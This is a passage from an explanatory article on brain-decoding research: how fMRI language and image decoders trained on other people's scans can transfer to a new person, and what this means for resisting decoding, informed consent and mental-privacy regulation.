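This accounts for part of the disagreement. Tang and Huth's transferred models still did better when the goal participant had supplied more than three hours of scans, so the methods probably matter too. The pooling study relied on its networks to learn the correspondence between people, rather than fitting a converter to matched scans. It suggests that functional alignment smooths the data, which makes the encoding model more stable. This smoothing need not be a flaw, because a converted scan keeps mainly what the goal participant's responses have in common with another person's, and much of what it discards will be noise.

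Recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain support this reading. In *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment with large language models* (2025), eight people listened to the same podcast. The researchers estimated the patterns the listeners shared and used them to clean up each person's recordings. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses rose 37 percent, from 0.188 to 0.257, with only 30 minutes of data from each person.

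## What transfer changes about the privacy protections

In 2023, Tang and colleagues considered it a safeguard that each decoder worked for only one person. The converter is designed to get around that limit, so the safeguards need to be reassessed.

### The 2023 tests

Huth's team wanted to know whether somebody could train and run a decoder without a person's cooperation. They used decoders trained on other people's scans to try to decode the speech each participant was hearing. These decoders performed "barely above chance", according to MIT Technology Review's *Brain scans can translate a person's thoughts into words* (2023), and UT Austin News describes the results as unintelligible.

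The earlier two-voxel example shows why. The goal participant was hearing about driving, and the scan showed 0.1 and 1.1. If those numbers go straight into the reference participant's decoder, it treats the second voxel as one that responds to food. The squared differences then add up to 1.30 for "learn to drive" and 0.04 for "cook the dinner", so the decoder picks the second phrase.

The team also tested whether people could defeat a decoder they had helped to train. According to BBC Science Focus' *This machine can read your mind*, participants listened to a story while counting, naming animals or telling themselves a different story, which the team called "sabotaging the decoder". NIH reports that the decoder could not reproduce the story when participants named and imagined animals or told themselves another story, but its summary leaves out counting. Counting would probably interfere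 least, since it brings to mind few people or events that could compete with those in the story.

Science News reports that the decoder couldn't pick up the story if a participant wasn't paying attention to it, even without deliberate resistance. The decoder evidently depends on what a person is thinking about, not just on what reaches their ears.

These tests measured whether the decoder could recover a story that the experimenters were playing, not whether a person can keep a secret under questioning, when the question may bring the answer to mind. The substitute thoughts may also be decodable, since the same decoders could identify which of five stories a participant was imagining. Someone who resists by telling a different story may therefore reveal part of that story, even if they hide the first.

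Tang and colleagues concluded that a decoder needs the person's cooperation twice, once for training and again for use.

### Which protections still hold

That conclusion combines several protections, and the transfer studies affect them differently:

| Protection claimed or implied in 2023 | Status after the transfer studies |
|---|---|
| Another person's decoder does not work on you | Fails once somebody has scans that align the two of you |
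| Training takes many hours | About an hour is enough for a less accurate decoder |
| Training requires language data | Fails, since silent films are enough |
| You can resist while the decoder is in use | Probably holds, on the 2023 evidence |
| You have to be in a scanner | Holds |

Smithsonian Magazine's *Researchers use AI to decode words from brain scans* reported in 2023 that the AI could not interpret a person's thoughts without first studying hours of their brain scans. In February 2025 Huth told The Daily Texan that his team could build a person's language decoder from "an hour of data from people watching short movies".

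An hour of data produces a worse decoder, but the gist may be what matters for privacy. A decoder that recovers someone's unhappiness with a job has revealed something personal, even if it misses that the job was at an ice cream parlor.

The long recordings are still necessary, but they now come from the reference participants, who have to make them only once. The Austin group has published such recordings, which Sato and Kobayashi used to rebuild the 2023 decoder. An outsider could therefore start from public data, but would still need scans of the new person watching films and of a reference participant watching the same films.

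The claim that participants can resist decoding is best read as a 2023 finding that the group expects to apply to the new decoder. In the 2025 university release, Airhart writes that the results are unusable if participants resist, for example by thinking other thoughts. That sentence is almost identical to one in the 2023 release, and Airhart describes no new test. Tang and Huth also report no new test in their 2024 conference paper, and they cite the 2023 study for the claim that cooperation is necessary.

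That expectation is reasonable because a converter works only from the goal participant's brain activity. If thoughts of animals have displaced the story in that activity, little of the story remains to convert. Resistance may still fail against future decoders if they can detect fainter traces of the story.

Transfer also gives people a new opportunity to resist during alignment. Someone who daydreams through the films produces scans that no longer match the reference participant's, which should make the converter worse. Nobody has reported how much daydreaming it would take to resist this way, or whether a film holds a reluctant viewer's attention better than a radio story does.

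The need for a scanner is the strongest of the five protections. An fMRI machine fills a room, and the person must lie still inside it, so nobody can use one on a passer-by. But this protection depends on current hardware. Huth said in 2023 that the approach "should translate" to functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), a portable method that measures the same kind of blood-flow signal at lower resolution. A portable decoder would be much more useful to patients, but it would also remove the main obstacle to use outside a laboratory.

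### What a film volunteer agrees to

Under the 2023 method, people were unlikely to help train a language decoder without knowing it. Somebody who spends 16 hours listening to stories in a scanner can guess that the researchers are interested in language, but somebody who watches an hour of cartoons has no reason to. In their conference paper, Tang and Huth warn that using one modality for alignment and another for decoder training can "obscure the relationship" between the data people provide and the data that others can decode.

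Suppose a volunteer agrees to watch an hour of silent films for a study of vision. She signs a consent form that allows the researchers to record her responses and share the scans. She assumes that the scans can reveal only how she responded to the films.

If a woman is scanned while watching films, a decoder could turn those scans alone into little more than rough descriptions of what was on the screen. But the scans are also enough to fit a converter between her brain and that of a reference participant who has seen the same films. If she is later scanned again while listening to a story or imagining one, a decoder trained on other people may be able to put the gist into words. She would have cooperated at every stage without agreeing to language decoding.

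She could still defeat the decoder in the second scan by thinking about something else, but only if she knew that somebody was decoding her. In 2023 the need for cooperation was nearly a need for informed consent, because the training made the purpose fairly obvious, but now a person can cooperate without knowing what the scans are for.

A consent form therefore needs to do more than list what participants will see and hear. It also needs to explain that scans taken while they watch films can help others decode language from any further scan of them, and let them refuse that use.

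The same reasoning may apply to stored scans, although this is an inference that Tang and Huth did not test. An archive might hold one scan of a person watching a film and another of the same person resting. A laboratory could show the film to its own reference participants, fit a converter, and apply their decoders to the resting scan. The person would have no chance to resist because the scans would have been recorded years earlier.

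This probably wouldn't produce anything meaningful. The Austin decoders have worked on stories and films that the experimenters chose, and on scenes that participants were told to imagine. A resting mind wanders, and there is no transcript to check the decoded text against.

### Converters that need no shared stimuli

For images, the Kyoto group's method, described earlier, can already align brain activity between people who have never seen the same thing. Wang and colleagues tested this on 68 pairings of people from three collections of scans, 48 of which matched people from different collections.

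In one test they split the training pictures so that the two people in each pair had none in common. After correction for noise in the scans, the converted brain patterns had an average correlation of 0.56 with the patterns they were meant to match, about the same as when the pairs shared pictures. The group then reconstructed recognisable images from the converted scans, although the images made with its standard converters were harder to tell apart than those made with a person's own decoder.

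*Functional Brain-to-Brain Transformation with No Shared Data* (2024) is closer to the case of archived scans. It used one person's high-quality scans to improve models of other people's brains, including those of people in an old dataset who had viewed greyscale pictures in a different scanner. The model predicts brain responses from images and doesn't decode thoughts, but the study does show that scans can gain new uses long after they were collected.

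Both methods still require a record of what the new person was looking at, and neither study decoded language. The supplement by Wang and colleagues includes a test on eight-second sound clips, a few of which contain speech, but the features describe how the clips sound, not what the words mean. The nearest comparison for language is the pooling study described earlier, whose decoders gained very little from other people's data, whether or not those people had heard the same stories.

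A language version of the Kyoto method seems possible in principle. It would need transcripts of what the new person heard and a decoder that estimates the meaning of words from scans. The reference participants would then not need to have watched the same film as the new person, so the method could be used on many more archived scans.

### How much data image decoders need

In October 2026 several outlets reported on Brain-IT, an image decoder from Michal Irani's laboratory at the Weizmann Institute of Science. In *New AI Can Figure Out What You're Thinking About*, Landymore (2026) wrote that brain privacy "may soon go the way of the dodo". That headline goes well beyond the experiment, in which the decoder reconstructed pictures that people were looking at in the scanner.

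Brain-IT groups voxels from different people's brains by how similarly they respond, and uses the same model components for everyone. It predicts both the content of a picture and its rough layout, then passes these to an image generator. In *Brain-IT*, Beliy, Zalcher and colleagues (2026) report that one hour of scans from a new person gives results comparable to those of earlier methods trained on 40 hours.

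As with the Austin decoder, the hour of scans adapts a system already trained on other people's data. Avi Blizovsky (2026) makes this point in the Hebrew article *Weizmann researchers reconstruct images from brain activity* and adds that the experiments do not show an ability to read free thoughts, intentions or dreams. The one-hour figure is not new. Scotti, Tripathy and colleagues (2024), in *MindEye2*, had already trained an image decoder on seven people and adapted it to another with an hour of scans.

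Some image decoders need even less. In *ZEBRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues in Hong Kong (2025) train a network to separate the part of a brain response that depends on the person from the part that depends on the picture's meaning. Their decoder needs no earlier scans of a new person, and on several measures it did about as well as decoders adjusted to that person. *Meta-learning In-Context Enables Training-Free Cross Subject Brain Decoding* (2026) also avoids retraining, using a model that infers how a new brain responds from examples supplied when it is used.

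If a language decoder could do what ZEBRA does for pictures, it would not need an alignment session, and training would no longer require the person's cooperation. The person would still have to be in a scanner and could presumably still resist. But the step from pictures to language may be large. Image decoders work on responses to a picture the person is looking at, and experimenters can show thousands of pictures one at a time. A story is continuous, and each scan blurs many words together.

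### Views on mental privacy

Tang and Huth have supported regulation since the first decoder appeared. In 2023 Tang told BBC Science Focus that it was "very important to regulate what brain data can and cannot be used for". In their conference paper, they call for greater public awareness of the uses of brain data, and for new rights and regulations to protect mental privacy. They have filed a patent application related to the 2023 work, so they also have an interest in the technology's success. But they themselves pointed out the consent problem their new method creates.

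Kozlov (2025), writing in Nature on 5 November, reports that Huth worries about this research being used for surveillance, manipulation or discrimination. But Huth and Horikawa, whose decoder describes videos from brain activity, both said that their own models do not cross a line, because the models require consent and cannot discern private thoughts. "Nobody has shown you can do that, yet," Huth said.

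The published experiments support Huth on private thoughts, since even the imagined stories in his studies were ones that participants had agreed to imagine. The argument from consent is weaker, because the film method can work with someone who agreed to something else. A converter requires a person's participation, but only the researchers can make sure that the person knows what it is for.

Francisco Pereira of the US National Institute of Mental Health was also reassuring, telling Smithsonian Magazine in 2023 that he did not think anyone would use the decoder to violate people's privacy. Tommy Sprague, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, was more worried by Brain-IT. Landymore quotes him as finding the results impressive but saying that a way to extract people's thoughts "surreptitiously" would be "worrisome in a lot of ways". Sprague's concern depends on covert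 use, which today's scanners do not allow, so he and Huth may disagree less about present decoders than about how reassuring their limits are.

Another, more specific worry about semantic decoders comes from *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, which compares them with decoders that read the brain's commands to the speech muscles. Those commands are usually weak unless a person is deliberately trying to speak, so the attempt acts as a form of permission. Semantic decoders lack this check because they work on activity that arises whenever someone follows a story or watches a film. This makes them promising for people with aphasia but also better suited to surveillance.

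Recordings from implanted electrodes complicate this contrast. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* found that the motor cortex of four participants represented silent speech in much the same way as attempted speech. When participants silently spoke sentences on instruction, the decoder got between 26 and 54 percent of the words wrong. It also picked up fragments of inner speech that nobody had told them to produce, as they counted or answered a prompt. But it could not produce intelligible sentences from free thinking, which is the same limit that Huth described.

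*Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* distinguishes decoding mental content from making statistical inferences about a person, such as their personality or their risk of a psychiatric illness. These inferences do not require a decoder or a converter. The film volunteer's hour of scans might support some of them even if she never entered a scanner again. A law that protected only the content of thoughts would not cover such inferences.
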